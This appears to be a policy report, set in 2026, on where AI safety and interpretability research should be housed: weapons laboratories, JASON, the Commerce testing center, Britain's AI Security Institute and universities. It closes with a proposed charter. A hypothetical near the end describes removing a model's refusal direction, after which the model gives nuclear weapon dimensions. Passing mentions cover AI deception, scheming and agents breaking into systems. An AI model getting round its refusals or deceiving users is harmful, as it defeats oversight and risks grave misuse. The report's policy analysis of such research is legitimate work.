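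The subject has become more sensitive since 2006. NNSA plans to make at least 80 pits a year at Los Alamos and at a new plant in South Carolina. The two factories will probably cost more than $30 billion. In November 2019 JASON urged NNSA, in a short letter on plutonium, to re-establish pit production "expeditiously". NNSA used the letter to help justify its plans, according to *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’* (Liang, 2026).

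The letter's timing is awkward because NNSA had rescued the group in April and extended its contract in January. There is no evidence that the letter was a returned favor, though a suspicious reader could take it as one. The members may simply have thought that a country with nuclear weapons should be able to replace worn-out parts. Even so, independent advisers are better off when their sponsor has not recently rescued them.

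Congress then ordered a new study, which JASON finished in March 2026. Its unclassified summary, *Plutonium Aging* (2026), reports that the plutonium in the stockpile seems to be aging slowly and that the changes observed so far "do not call into question present weapons performance". It also supports building pit factories that "may be needed" if aging causes problems later.

NNSA marked this two-page summary for itself and its contractors only. When the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group, asked for it, NNSA sent a copy with all the findings blanked out, citing a law that protects internal deliberations, not nuclear secrets. In the group's *NNSA Fully Redacts Vital Documents on Nuclear Weapon Cores* (2026), Dylan Spaulding, one of its scientists, asked whether NNSA was suppressing analysis that didn't suit its program. NNSA relented and released the summary on August 7, but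 it has withheld the full report.

Both sides now claim support from the summary. *Once secret report on atomic weapons production released as greens fight plans* (Fretwell, 2026) quotes a news release in which Jay Coghlan of Nuclear Watch New Mexico said the excuse of aging plutonium "doesn't really hold water", but NNSA disagrees. The findings weaken the case for hurrying but don't remove the case for being able to make pits. *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits* (Spaulding and Asplund, 2026) reported in October that NNSA was still trying to speed up production.

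NNSA had no good reason to hide the summary. It contains no weapon designs, and NNSA released it three weeks later, which suggests that it was harmless. But the members wrote an inconvenient conclusion even though NNSA was their customer, and Congress and the public eventually read it.

### What JASON has written about AI

The Defense Department asked the group about AI in 2016. Members wrote in a January 2017 report that the "broad and unforeseen successes" of neural networks had "jolted" the field, according to FAS. They also noted that nobody could fully explain how a large network reached its answers, which is a serious weakness in a weapon. Interpretability researchers now work on this problem.

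They were much less worried about AI escaping human control, as the headline of Motherboard's *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity* suggests. That view looks too relaxed now that AI agents have broken into other people's computer systems. The mistake shows that physicists can misjudge a field outside their own even when they are independent. It doesn't show that the members were telling the Pentagon what it wanted to hear, because few experts in 2016 expected such rapid progress.

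A later study bears more directly on whether AI research could become secret. In 2023, the National Science Foundation (NSF), the civilian agency that funds much university science, asked JASON how to identify research that might need protection. Congress had encouraged NSF to help compile a list of all its projects that might affect foreign military operations. JASON's members advised against keeping a comprehensive list of sensitive subjects. They thought NSF should judge each project separately, by how close it was to practical use and how directly that use would affect national security.

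Kemp and colleagues used clocks as an example. A laboratory clock accurate to one part in 10¹⁹ is a scientific achievement, but a clock 10,000 times less accurate may be more sensitive for national security if it fits in a one-liter box and has already worked in space, because the military could put it in a satellite. Officials who classified all work on "precise clocks" would restrict the wrong work. The same reasoning is an argument against making all research on deceptive AI secret, which would include the probe study.

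The members also warned that formal controls make research more expensive and drive people away from it. NSF published the report in March 2024. Openness was easier for NSF than for NNSA because the study contained no weapons data and the advice suited an agency that funds open research.

### How independent is the group?

FAS listed the main objections to JASON in 2006: the group doesn't publicize its membership, its meetings are closed, most of its publications are classified, and its influence is hard to assess. A Physics Today review of *The Jasons*, Ann Finkbeiner's history of the group, describes the conflict physicists face between advising on national security and staying independent.

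The clearances threaten independence more subtly than the money does. An agency can stop sharing secrets with advisers it dislikes, so members may soften their criticism to keep their access. Outsiders can't measure how often this happens. But when the members refused to accept DARPA's candidates, they showed they were willing to risk both money and access over something they cared about.

An agency that controls which reports are released can distort the public record even if every report is honest. Suppose JASON writes ten reports on an agency's projects, five favorable and five critical, and the agency publishes four of the favorable ones and one of the critical ones. Then 80 percent of the reports the public sees are favorable, compared with 50 percent of those JASON wrote. The agency can also choose not to ask JASON about its weakest project.

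The group's defenders reply that nobody without clearances could have done this work. The 1995 study needed data on every type of weapon in the stockpile, and an outsider who reached the same conclusion would have been guessing. Officials were also more likely to believe people who had seen the classified data. The argument applies well to weapons research and to tests of whether an AI model knows how to build a bomb. It is much weaker for general AI safety research, because university scientists can examine public models without permission.

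### JASON and a board for AI safety research

On the four tests, JASON does well on its conclusions but poorly on almost everything else. Several agencies pay it, but losing its main contract has twice nearly closed the group. Sponsors choose nearly all the questions and decide who can read the answers. The agency that holds the contract can end it, although Congress has shown it will object.

An outside board for AI safety research at a weapons laboratory could copy JASON's best features, with members who choose their successors and earn their living elsewhere. But JASON only answers questions its sponsors ask. If Livermore moved two people from the probe group to weapons work and let the study lapse, a board like JASON would hear about it only if NNSA asked for a review. To oversee the research, the board would need to start its own inquiries and see how the laboratory was using its staff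 and computers. It would also need a way to publish an unclassified summary even if the sponsor objects, since NNSA withheld one that Congress had ordered.

An AI board would have more trouble finding members than JASON did. Many tenured professors understood nuclear weapons physics and didn't work for a weapons laboratory, but many of the people who know the most about advanced AI work for the companies whose models the board would have to judge. A board of professors might repeat the mistake of 2017, while a board of company scientists would have reasons to judge a model leniently. Two of DARPA's three candidates were Silicon Valley executives. An AI board would probably need a few people from the industry, provided that the sponsor didn't pick them.

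## Would a civilian host protect AI safety research better?

Moving AI safety research to a civilian host would protect it from some pressures at a weapons laboratory, such as competition from warhead work and strict limits on foreign staff, but it wouldn't guarantee that results would be published. In June 2026, Trump administration officials told the Commerce Department's small civilian center for testing AI to stop publishing its reports.

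### The Commerce Department's testing center

The center began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025 and later the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency responsible for measurement standards. Companies voluntarily let it test their models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May.

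The center used to publish some of its evaluations. In a June letter to two White House officials, Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, praised its reports on models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. A government has little reason to hide faults in a foreign competitor's product, so publishing those reports was a weak test of the center's independence.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created the classified process for testing models' hacking abilities. About a week later, officials told the center to pause its public reports while the government put the order into effect, according to a *Wall Street Journal* story summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Budd asked the White House to let the center publish "to the extent possible". Five months later, the center still wasn't publishing its research, according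 to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story.

The center has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the administration's dislike of Anthropic was part of the reason. SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months* reports that his successor, Chris Fall, left after three months and that NIST's director took over temporarily.

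Meanwhile the White House took more control. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, the Commerce Secretary had invited both men to help manage the center. A White House official blamed the move on coordination problems with Commerce. In November, two former government officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

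Critics worry that the White House will politicize decisions about dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that officials will tone down the center's findings to please the technology industry. Others think closeness to the president could bring the center more attention and perhaps more money.

Their argument is somewhat persuasive, because the center had little influence where it was. Transformer reports that the Commerce Department used export controls in 2026 to block two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The center seems to have tested one of them only days earlier, but its results apparently affected the decision less than advisers and business leaders with access to the president did. No law requires federal officials or AI companies to listen to the center.

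But influence within the government doesn't help an outside researcher who needs to know that a safety method has failed. Nobody has shown that the White House changed any of the center's findings, but outsiders couldn't tell if it had, because the reports are private.

The White House has not been open about its own part in the testing either. It finalized a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August but didn't release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for records and reached an agreement with the administration in September. Cairncross's office then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

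National security was already a large part of the center's work. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes a task force on national-security risks that the center set up, while it was still called the AI Safety Institute, with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health. In October 2026 Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of coordinating federal AI policy. A civilian center can therefore take on security priorities without moving to a weapons laboratory.

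Congress may give the center a firmer legal basis. In June the House Science Committee voted unanimously to write it into law and authorize $20 million a year through 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that amount "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it. A law would make the center harder to abolish but might not protect its right to publish. NNSA also exists by law, and it still tried to withhold JASON's plutonium summary.

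Some lawmakers have considered moving the center from the Commerce Department to another department, such as Energy, partly because Commerce exists mainly to promote economic growth, which could conflict with safety. A move to Energy might free the center from pressure to help American companies but expose it to pressure from the weapons program.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

The closest foreign equivalent is the AI Security Institute, part of the British government's science department, DSIT. It has much more money than CAISSI. DSIT allotted it £66 million for the financial year 2025–26 and planned £60 million a year after that until 2030. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million ($161 million), according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If the new money were spread evenly over four years, it would raise the yearly budget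 by half, to £90 million.

The Associated Press puts CAISSI's $10 million a year at about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, while Transformer says the British institute gets almost six times as much as CAISSI. Both are about right. At October's exchange rate, £60 million is roughly $80 million, which gives the first ratio. Transformer also counts a $10 million government loan, spread over two years, which raises the American total to $15 million a year. The British budget of £66 million is just under six times that.

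By spring 2026 the institute had more than 100 technical staff and had tested over 30 advanced models, according to DSIT. It publishes a report on trends in advanced AI and gives away Inspect, its software for testing models. It has also published a study in *Science* on how AI models persuade people. Transformer reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents on several 2026 models list weaknesses that the British institute found but none that the American center found.

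In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025), then the science minister, told a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute also formed a partnership with the Defence Ministry's science laboratory. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, the AI Now Institute took this as a sign that the government was turning toward military uses of AI, and warned that the systems' weaknesses could themselves endanger national security.

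The institute seems to have continued its broader work after the name change. Eight months later, a minister still listed "risks from autonomous systems" among its subjects, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute*. The persuasion study also came out after the change, though it may have started earlier. But a list of subjects doesn't show how many people work on each. Better evidence would be a count of the institute's staff and papers by subject before and after February 2025, including any work for the Defence Ministry that it can't publish.

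The institute is at least as close to political power as CAISSI. It is a government directorate, and Transformer reports that it once appointed a former AI chief from GCHQ, Britain's electronic spying agency, as interim director. Its vice-chair, Jade Leung, also advises the government's AI task force on security, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Yet the institute kept publishing while CAISSI stopped. Reporting to senior politicians doesn't have to mean secrecy, but the institute's openness depends on ministers continuing to want it.

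In November 2026 the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, warned ministers that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof the methods will work for more powerful systems (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026, as reported in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). The prime minister's office published the letter the next day.

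That is a good sign, but the warning also suited Burnham, who that same day told a parliamentary committee that he wanted an international agreement on AI in 2027. A harder test would be a report that embarrassed the government, such as one showing that a model it had just bought was unsafe.

The institute also depends on AI companies because it tests their unreleased models under voluntary agreements. It would have to be careful about publishing anything that might lead a company to stop cooperating.

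### A proposed national AI laboratory

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a new laboratory under the Commerce Department. Like Livermore and Los Alamos, it would be a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), and a contractor would hire its staff. Its work would include measuring what AI models can do, finding security risks, setting technical standards and advising on export controls.

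The main argument for this arrangement is that a contractor can pay more than a government office. According to the proposal, new PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the pay limit for most federal employees, and senior researchers earn at least five times that limit. If the limit were $200,000, hiring 25 new PhDs at industry rates would use up CAISSI's entire $10 million, leaving nothing for computers. The laboratory wouldn't need to match industry pay, because some researchers would accept less for the freedom to study basic questions and publish the answers.

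A prototype of the proposed laboratory would have dozens of researchers and support staff and cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The group compares the full version to a Defense Department software center with about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million, which is about 4 percent of what the Energy Department requested for Livermore in 2027. The laboratory could run on so little because it would mostly test models that companies had already trained. Even a large testing program needs only millions of dollars' worth of computer time a year, while training a leading model can cost hundreds of millions.

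This laboratory would suit the group with the probe better than any other possible US government host. The proposal specifically includes research on interpretability, robustness and control, so the group wouldn't have to invent a connection to nuclear weapons. Most of the work would need no access to classified information.

But it might have to show a connection to trade. Under the proposal, the laboratory would help American companies sell AI abroad by making their products more trusted. A good testing program could do that, much as crash tests help sell safe cars. If, however, the probe showed three leading American models deceiving their users just as Commerce officials were recommending those models to foreign governments, the officials would have an obvious reason to ask for a delay.

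The weapons laboratories show that an FFRDC isn't independent merely because a contractor runs it. The proposal acknowledges that the Energy Department's supervision of its laboratories has led to complaints of micromanagement, and that FFRDCs can drift from their original missions. It favors having the sponsor set the aims and the laboratory choose the projects, which would help with the choice of research questions. But the proposal would also have an expanded CAISSI supervise the laboratory, and CAISSI's staff now seem to answer to the White House.

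Setting up the laboratory would take about 18 months after the first announcement, judging by recent examples.

### What companies publish about themselves

AI companies largely decide what the public learns about their models. In September 2026 President Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. Two months later his administration still hadn't said how it would check that they were policing themselves, ABC News reported.

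The companies do publish some unflattering results, including the weaknesses the British institute found in their models. But readers can't easily tell what a company has left out. Anthropic and OpenAI at least announced that they were withholding the methods behind their cryptography findings.

A company may have a good safety reason to keep a finding private. But publishing it may also help competitors or embarrass the company in front of customers, and outsiders usually can't tell how much each reason affected the decision.

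Outside evaluators who control what they publish could make a company more open than it would be on its own, if the company gives them access.

A company's own safety researchers have the best access, because they can study a model before its release and record its activations directly. But the company also pays them, decides what they can publish and can move them to product work. If the probe group worked at a company, it could test the probe on the newest and largest models, but a competitor's customers might never hear that the probe had failed.

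### Universities and charities

Universities usually give researchers the most freedom to publish. The Federation of American Scientists reports that many leading industry researchers have looked for university jobs, despite much lower pay, because they want to choose their own work. A group studying public models also doesn't need permission from any company.

A civilian host's main problems are money and computers. A university group can already ask for help from a national pool of computing resources for AI researchers, which began as a pilot program in 2024, but the government would be paying for the computers. Obernolte also sponsors a bill to make the pool permanent, which the House Science Committee approved 29 to 0 in June. He worries that advanced research might otherwise happen only "behind closed doors" at large companies.

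Lack of access to companies' unreleased models may matter less than it seems. The AI Security Institute compared models on cybersecurity tasks and found that two leading models with public weights performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If the gap is similar for deception, a university group could study models only a few months behind the best closed ones. The gap might not be similar, though, because two models with the same hacking skill may have had very different safety training, and a company could release a closed model with new problems before any model with public weights had them.

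Charities also influence research by choosing what to fund. If one foundation pays for most of the work in a field, researchers will learn which proposals it likes, much as postwar physicists learned what the Navy liked. A foundation can influence public debate too. Coefficient Giving, a charity, is the main funder of the publication Transformer, whose analysis of CAISSI mentions an idea from one of the charity's managers. Transformer discloses the funding, so readers can take it into account.

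Charitable funding can also end when a grant comes up for renewal. A university could keep paying the group's leader, especially if the leader has a permanent post, but the group would probably lose its programmers and computer time.

### Which problems are peculiar to weapons laboratories?

The table applies the four tests to each host as of early December 2026. The national AI laboratory is only a proposal, so its entries describe the intended arrangement.

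| Host | Who pays | Who chooses the questions | Who can read the results | Who can end the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons laboratory | Mainly NNSA | NNSA and laboratory managers | The public, after review, unless officials restrict them | Managers, NNSA or Congress |
| CAISSI | Congress, through Commerce | Commerce and the White House | Government and the companies tested | The administration or Congress |
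| British institute | British government | The institute, within ministers' priorities | The public, for much of the work | Ministers |
| Proposed Commerce laboratory | Commerce | Commerce sets aims and the laboratory picks projects | The public, for most research | Commerce or Congress |
| AI company | The company | The company | Whoever the company chooses | The company |
| University with a charitable grant | The charity | Researchers, within the charity's interests | Usually everyone | The charity, at renewal |

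Every host on this list has a funder with its own interests, and that funder can stop the work or let the money run out. The hosts also all face pressure to study one subject instead of another. An AI company might prefer research that makes its product more reliable, and the Commerce Department might prefer research on Chinese models.

Even classification can happen outside the weapons laboratories. Officials could classify CAISI's findings just as they could Livermore's, though they would find it much harder to classify a university study that the government didn't fund.

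Four problems are much worse at a weapons laboratory:

- The December 2025 law ties NNSA's AI money to nuclear security missions, so researchers there have to justify general safety work in those terms.
- Managers can take people and computers away for an urgent warhead problem, and few would blame them.
- Citizens of China and several other countries generally can't enter the non-public areas, which rules out many good AI researchers.
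- Reviewers check papers before publication for weapons secrets, even when the research has nothing to do with weapons.

One advantage the weapons laboratories have over some civilian hosts is that classification has written rules a researcher can cite, including one against using it to hide embarrassing findings. The administration could pause CAISSI's reports without classifying them, and a company can withhold a finding the same way. The advantage is limited, since NNSA blanked out the findings in JASON's plutonium summary without claiming they were classified.

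If the probe group had moved from Livermore to CAISSI in the spring of 2026, it would no longer have competed with warhead work, but it might have lost its chance to publish by summer. A university with a charitable grant and time on a public supercomputer would have suited the group better, because its study uses public models and needs no classified information. A university would be a poor place to test whether a model can design a warhead, because it would lack the clearances and the experts to check the answers.

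## Which rules could keep safety research independent inside a national laboratory?

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, S. 2938, would give the Energy Department a national AI testing program but few rules to keep that program independent. Congress could add such rules, and several have worked elsewhere. But each protects against only some of the ways research could bend toward national-security missions, and most would make it harder for researchers to use the weapons laboratories' knowledge.

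### What S. 2938 would do

The bill's text on the U.S. Congress website gives the Secretary of Energy 90 days to set up the program "within the Department of Energy". It doesn't name an office or a laboratory, so the Secretary could choose NNSA, the Office of Science or a new office.

NNSA would have trouble running the whole program because the December 2025 law limits its AI money to nuclear security missions. According to the U.S. Code's *Appropriate scoping of artificial intelligence research within the administration*, that limit doesn't prevent the department from creating a lasting national-security AI research program outside NNSA. S. 2938 doesn't lift the limit and authorizes no new money for any office.

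The program would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The Secretary could propose a different definition, but Congress would have to pass it into law before it took effect, so a capable model trained with less computing might stay outside the program for years. Developers would have to hand over their code, training data and model weights on request. Any developer that refused to take part would be fined at least $1 million a day and couldn't release its model. The bill sets no passing standard, so a developer that took part could release a model even if it did badly.

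The list of risks includes scheming, loss of control, foreign adversaries using AI as a weapon, threats to critical infrastructure, and serious damage to civil liberties, economic competition or labor markets. It also includes failed attempts. The probe study would fit under "scheming behavior" without needing any connection to nuclear weapons.

The bill is much weaker on publication. The program would offer "standardized and classified testing", which could mean that all tests are classified or only some. Hawley said the bill would leave "Congress and the American people" better informed, according to Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill*. Congress would get a plan for federal oversight within 360 days, with yearly updates, but the bill neither requires the department to tell the public anything nor forbids it from doing so.

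Outside assessors would check the work only "to the extent feasible", and their assessments would also be classified. The same Secretary would design the tests, run them and recommend a permanent system of oversight. That system could include a new agency to take over the job, and few officials would be neutral about moving their own program elsewhere. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

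### The lapsed 2024 bill

Senator Joe Manchin's Department of Energy AI Act, introduced in July 2024, was mainly a research bill. It defined alignment as safety research meant to keep AI acting as people intend, and would have required the department to study alignment, reliability and other aspects of safety. AGORA's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024) lists the bill as defunct.

The bill would have authorized $2.4 billion a year for five years. It would have placed AI research centers at at least eight national laboratories, chosen by merit review, and given each center at least $30 million a year. Eight centers at that minimum would have cost $240 million a year, a tenth of the total. An interpretability group could have joined one of them, but each center's main goal would have had to advance the department's science, energy and national security mission.

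A separate program would have evaluated AI risks, but the bill set no minimum budget for it. The Secretary would have had to consult five officials, four of them responsible for defense, intelligence or homeland security. The program's list of risks began with classified information, weapons and malware, and ended with AI systems deceiving human operators and acting against human intentions. With those advisers and no reserved funds, the program could easily have done little work on deception, although the order of the list wouldn't have determined how officials spent money.

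Manchin's bill offered researchers much more money than S. 2938 does, but it gave the department no power to make companies submit their models. Neither bill required the department to publish its findings.

### Where the bills stand

S. 2938 went to the Senate Commerce Committee the day it was introduced. In March 2026 Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican on the committee, became a cosponsor. Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) suggested that her support might get the bill considered, but that AI industry opposition might still stop it. By June the U.S. Congress record showed no further action. In September, while the sponsors were pressing for a vote, Solender reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson had signaled the House would not act on AI before the election.

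Senate leaders were working on a different bill that would let the government block the release of unsafe models, but the negotiators disagreed about who should run the tests (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Two weeks later, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled.

The House's ATOMIC Act gives the weapons laboratories the clearest role. The national laboratories would test advanced models for nuclear risks, including deceptive behavior and ways around safeguards, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (2026). This work would fit within NNSA's existing limits on AI funding.

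Two other proposals would leave the Commerce Department in charge but involve the laboratories. The U.S. Congress' *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a Senate bill, would write the department's AI testing center into law. According to PolicyRisk, the bill would also link the center with the national laboratories in a testing program, and users would normally have to reimburse the laboratories for their help. A June House draft has a similar program, with the Energy Secretary among its leaders, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026).

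The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then will lapse. The sponsors will have to start again, which would give them a chance to add safeguards.

### A separate civilian budget

Funding from outside NNSA would do most to keep research questions from shifting toward weapons work. A group with its own civilian budget wouldn't need to describe a study of AI office assistants as a nuclear security project. The genome and climate programs at Livermore both had civilian sponsors, and neither turned into weapons research.

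The climate program also shows how this protection can fail. Congress raised the budget for climate modeling, but the department described plans to use the money for other kinds of modeling. A law creating an AI safety program should therefore specify both the amount and the purpose of the money. Funding for several years at a time would help too, since a group that might have to close any October has trouble hiring.

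The budget line has to be large enough to pay for a meaningful number of researchers. Suppose a Livermore researcher costs $500,000 a year, including overhead. If the Commerce center had to reimburse the laboratory, 20 researchers would use up the center's entire $10 million budget.

Even when a civilian agency funds a safety study, managers could move its researchers to urgent weapons work. They could charge the researchers' time to the weapons account, so the study would stop even though its budget was untouched. A rule could limit such transfers to a few months and require the laboratory to report them to the civilian sponsor.

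### A site outside the fence

Livermore shares an open campus with Sandia's neighboring California site, where people without clearances can work with laboratory staff. Putting the safety group there would make it easier to bring in students and visitors, and its members would spend less time among weapons scientists. The genome project similarly put its sequencing plant in Walnut Creek.

Some restrictions would remain even on the campus. If visitors need a badge to enter the group's offices, the building might count as a non-public area, where the law generally bars citizens of China and several other countries. The laboratory should settle the building's status before it hires anyone.

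Livermore would also still employ the group. Its managers would set the members' pay and promotions, and its reviewers would read the group's papers. An open campus is a poor safeguard on its own because the lab would still control the work, even if more people could enter the building.

### Open work and prompt review

If research were unclassified by default, anyone who wanted to keep it secret would have to justify doing so. President Reagan adopted a similar principle for basic research in 1985, directing that results stay unrestricted as far as possible and that the government use classification when national security required control. Berkeley goes further by doing no classified research on its site.

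The current proposals let officials choose whether evaluations are classified. A June text from the House Science Committee (2026) would let the Commerce center agree with companies on "classified or unclassified evaluations, as appropriate". The rule should require a named official to give written reasons for classifying a result. It should also require written reasons for withholding an unclassified result, because NNSA withheld JASON's plutonium summary without claiming it was classified.

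Companies can cause a similar problem. Under the Senate's Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act, a company would decide which of the material it supplied was confidential. The center could release pooled results that don't identify the company, but it might struggle to publish a warning about one faulty model. A laboratory could avoid some of this by refusing agreements that let a company veto its findings.

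A deadline for publication review would do little to prevent delay unless missing it had consequences. In 1972 a federal appeals court said the CIA should decide within 30 days whether a former officer could publish a manuscript, yet authors have since complained of waits of many months.

Laboratories could sort papers by topic before reviewing them. If a quick check found no weapons topics, the authors could publish after 30 days without a response. Papers that might contain weapons information would still need approval, because a missed deadline doesn't make it legal to publish a secret. If their review ran late, they would go to a more senior official, and an outside panel would be told about the delay. The weakness of this rule is that a cautious reviewer could flag every paper as needing approval.

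### Questions from outside scientists

An outside panel could approve the group's yearly plan, so that neither NNSA nor the laboratory's managers could quietly swap one research question for another. The international panel that oversees climate model comparison has this kind of power, but JASON doesn't because its sponsors choose the questions.

Panels fail most easily when a sponsor can dissolve them. In 2025 the Energy Department closed six outside committees that advised the Office of Science and replaced them with one. Congress could make an AI panel harder to remove by creating it in law and letting members choose their successors.

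A panel also needs some control over funding. If it can only advise, the sponsor can ignore it and fund something else. But outside scientists have their own interests. A panel of interpretability researchers would probably favor interpretability, even when the public would learn more from a simpler test of a model's behavior.

### Copies held elsewhere

Copies of the group's data and code can preserve its work if the group is closed, though they can't prevent the closure. GenBank and the climate archive both had such copies.

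Storage is cheap enough to make it practical. Suppose a model has 80 layers, and the group records 8,192 numbers at each layer for 100,000 questions, using two bytes for each number. The total is

80 × 8,192 × 2 × 100,000 ≈ 131 billion bytes

or 131 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Recording the same numbers for every word of long answers could take hundreds of times as much space, though a university could still store it.

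Outside copies protect finished work better than unfinished work. Another university can rerun the group's code, but it may not have the computer time to extend the study or the people who understood why an experiment failed. The group also can't deposit a company's private weights without permission. And if a copy turns out to contain classified information, the laboratory will have to try to get it back from everyone who downloaded it.

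### Separate standards and tests

An official who both sets a safety standard and applies it can relax the standard when a favored model is about to fail. Executive Order 14409 creates this risk by giving the NSA director a part in both jobs. S. 2938 doesn't, because the Secretary of Energy could only recommend standards to Congress. But Congress would rely on advice from the official who ran the tests.

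Senator Maria Cantwell's October framework would have NIST write the standards and require an independent audit to confirm that a model met them before its release, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). Roll Call reports that the framework doesn't yet have legislative text or settled penalties. FedRAMP, the government's cloud computing program, already divides the work similarly, with outside assessors examining a company's security and federal agencies making the final decision. The Federation of American Scientists recommends copying this procedure for AI.

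Dividing the work between two bodies helps only if they are independent of each other. NIST and the Energy Department both answer to the president, who could pressure both at once. If companies could choose and pay their own auditors, the auditors would have a reason to be lenient.

The standard may also leave out the government's own AI. The June House draft of the U.S. Congress' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) defines interpretability well, and that definition includes finding the causes of "deceptive" behavior. But its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from lawful federal activity, so an auditor who followed it would have little reason to examine the models that weapons scientists use.

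### A one-page charter

Suppose the group with the probe gets permission to work on Livermore's open campus under this charter:

1. The group studies how AI models produce their answers, including wrong answers to questions they could have answered correctly. It publishes methods that other people can use.
2. The Office of Science pays $6 million a year for five years. Defense and intelligence agencies may supply no more than a fifth of the budget.
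3. A panel of nine outside scientists approves the yearly plan and chooses its own new members. At most two may work for AI companies, and at least two must hold clearances.
4. The laboratory may borrow staff for urgent weapons work for up to 90 days, and must tell the panel when it does.
5. All work starts unclassified. Reviewers have 30 days to approve a paper, and may take 60 more if they give the panel a written reason.
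6. After review, the group deposits its data, code and altered models at two universities.
7. The group designs tests but doesn't decide whether any model passes.
8. The Office of Science and the laboratory must each give a year's notice before ending the group.

In its second year, the group tests a public model whose developer has trained it to refuse dangerous requests. The group uses its probe to find a direction in the model's activations that is strong when the model withholds an answer. As in its earlier experiments, the group subtracts that direction to see whether the model will then answer. It does, and some answers give exact dimensions for part of a nuclear weapon.

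Nobody in the group knows whether the dimensions are right. The researchers stop the experiment, disconnect the computer and call the laboratory's classification office. A cleared weapons designer then reads 40 of the answers and finds that one is accurate and has never been made public.

The charter can't keep that answer unclassified, because the Atomic Energy Act overrides it. The laboratory moves the answer, the question that produced it and the computer files to its classified side. The sixth rule helped here, since the group hadn't yet sent these files to the universities. The drawback is that if the department had closed the group that week, there would have been no outside copy of the unreviewed work.

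Deciding what to publish in the paper is harder. The accurate answer came from a public model, so anyone with the method could repeat the experiment at home. A reviewer could reasonably want to withhold the step that removes the direction. But without that step, readers couldn't tell whether the probe had found a cause of the behavior or just something correlated with it.

The group proposes to demonstrate the step on a small model it has trained to hide harmless invented facts. It points out that in 2024 researchers published a similar way to remove a model's refusals, so withholding the general method would protect very little. The reviewer uses the extra 60 days to warn the developer, then approves the paper without the name of the public model or the location of the direction. The warning may help with the developer's next model, but nobody can recall the copies already downloaded.

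A less sympathetic reviewer could have classified the whole paper. The panel's two cleared members could have read the reasons and objected, but the charter gives them no power to overrule the decision. They couldn't easily complain in public either, because even saying that the laboratory had withheld a result about a particular model might confirm that the model contains real weapons information. The panel could safely publish a yearly count of withheld papers without naming any models, which would at least show whether the number was rising.

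NNSA would also want to follow up on the discovery. Under the charter, it could fund a separate cleared team to do so while the original group returned to its own plan. But no charter can stop two of the group's best people from taking better-paid jobs on the new team.

The charter's strength would depend on the type of document that contained it. A laboratory director could drop an internal policy at any time. The department could write the rules into the laboratory's contract, but a law would last longer because the department and the contractor could agree to remove the rules from the contract.

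### What independence costs

An open group would know less about secret threats. Intelligence agencies may learn that a foreign government is training models to behave well in tests and badly afterwards, but they couldn't tell researchers who lack clearances. A cleared adviser could suggest that the group study a certain kind of model without saying why, much as NNSA gave Anthropic a list of warning signs without the secrets behind it. The group would have to take the suggestion on trust, and a sponsor could use such suggestions to steer its research.

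A group on the open campus would also have less contact with weapons experts. It might wait days for someone with the right clearance to look at a model's strange answer, while a team inside the secure area could ask a weapons designer that afternoon. Nor could the open-campus group study the OpenAI models that run on Los Alamos's classified Venado computer, even though deception by a model that helps with weapons research could be unusually dangerous.

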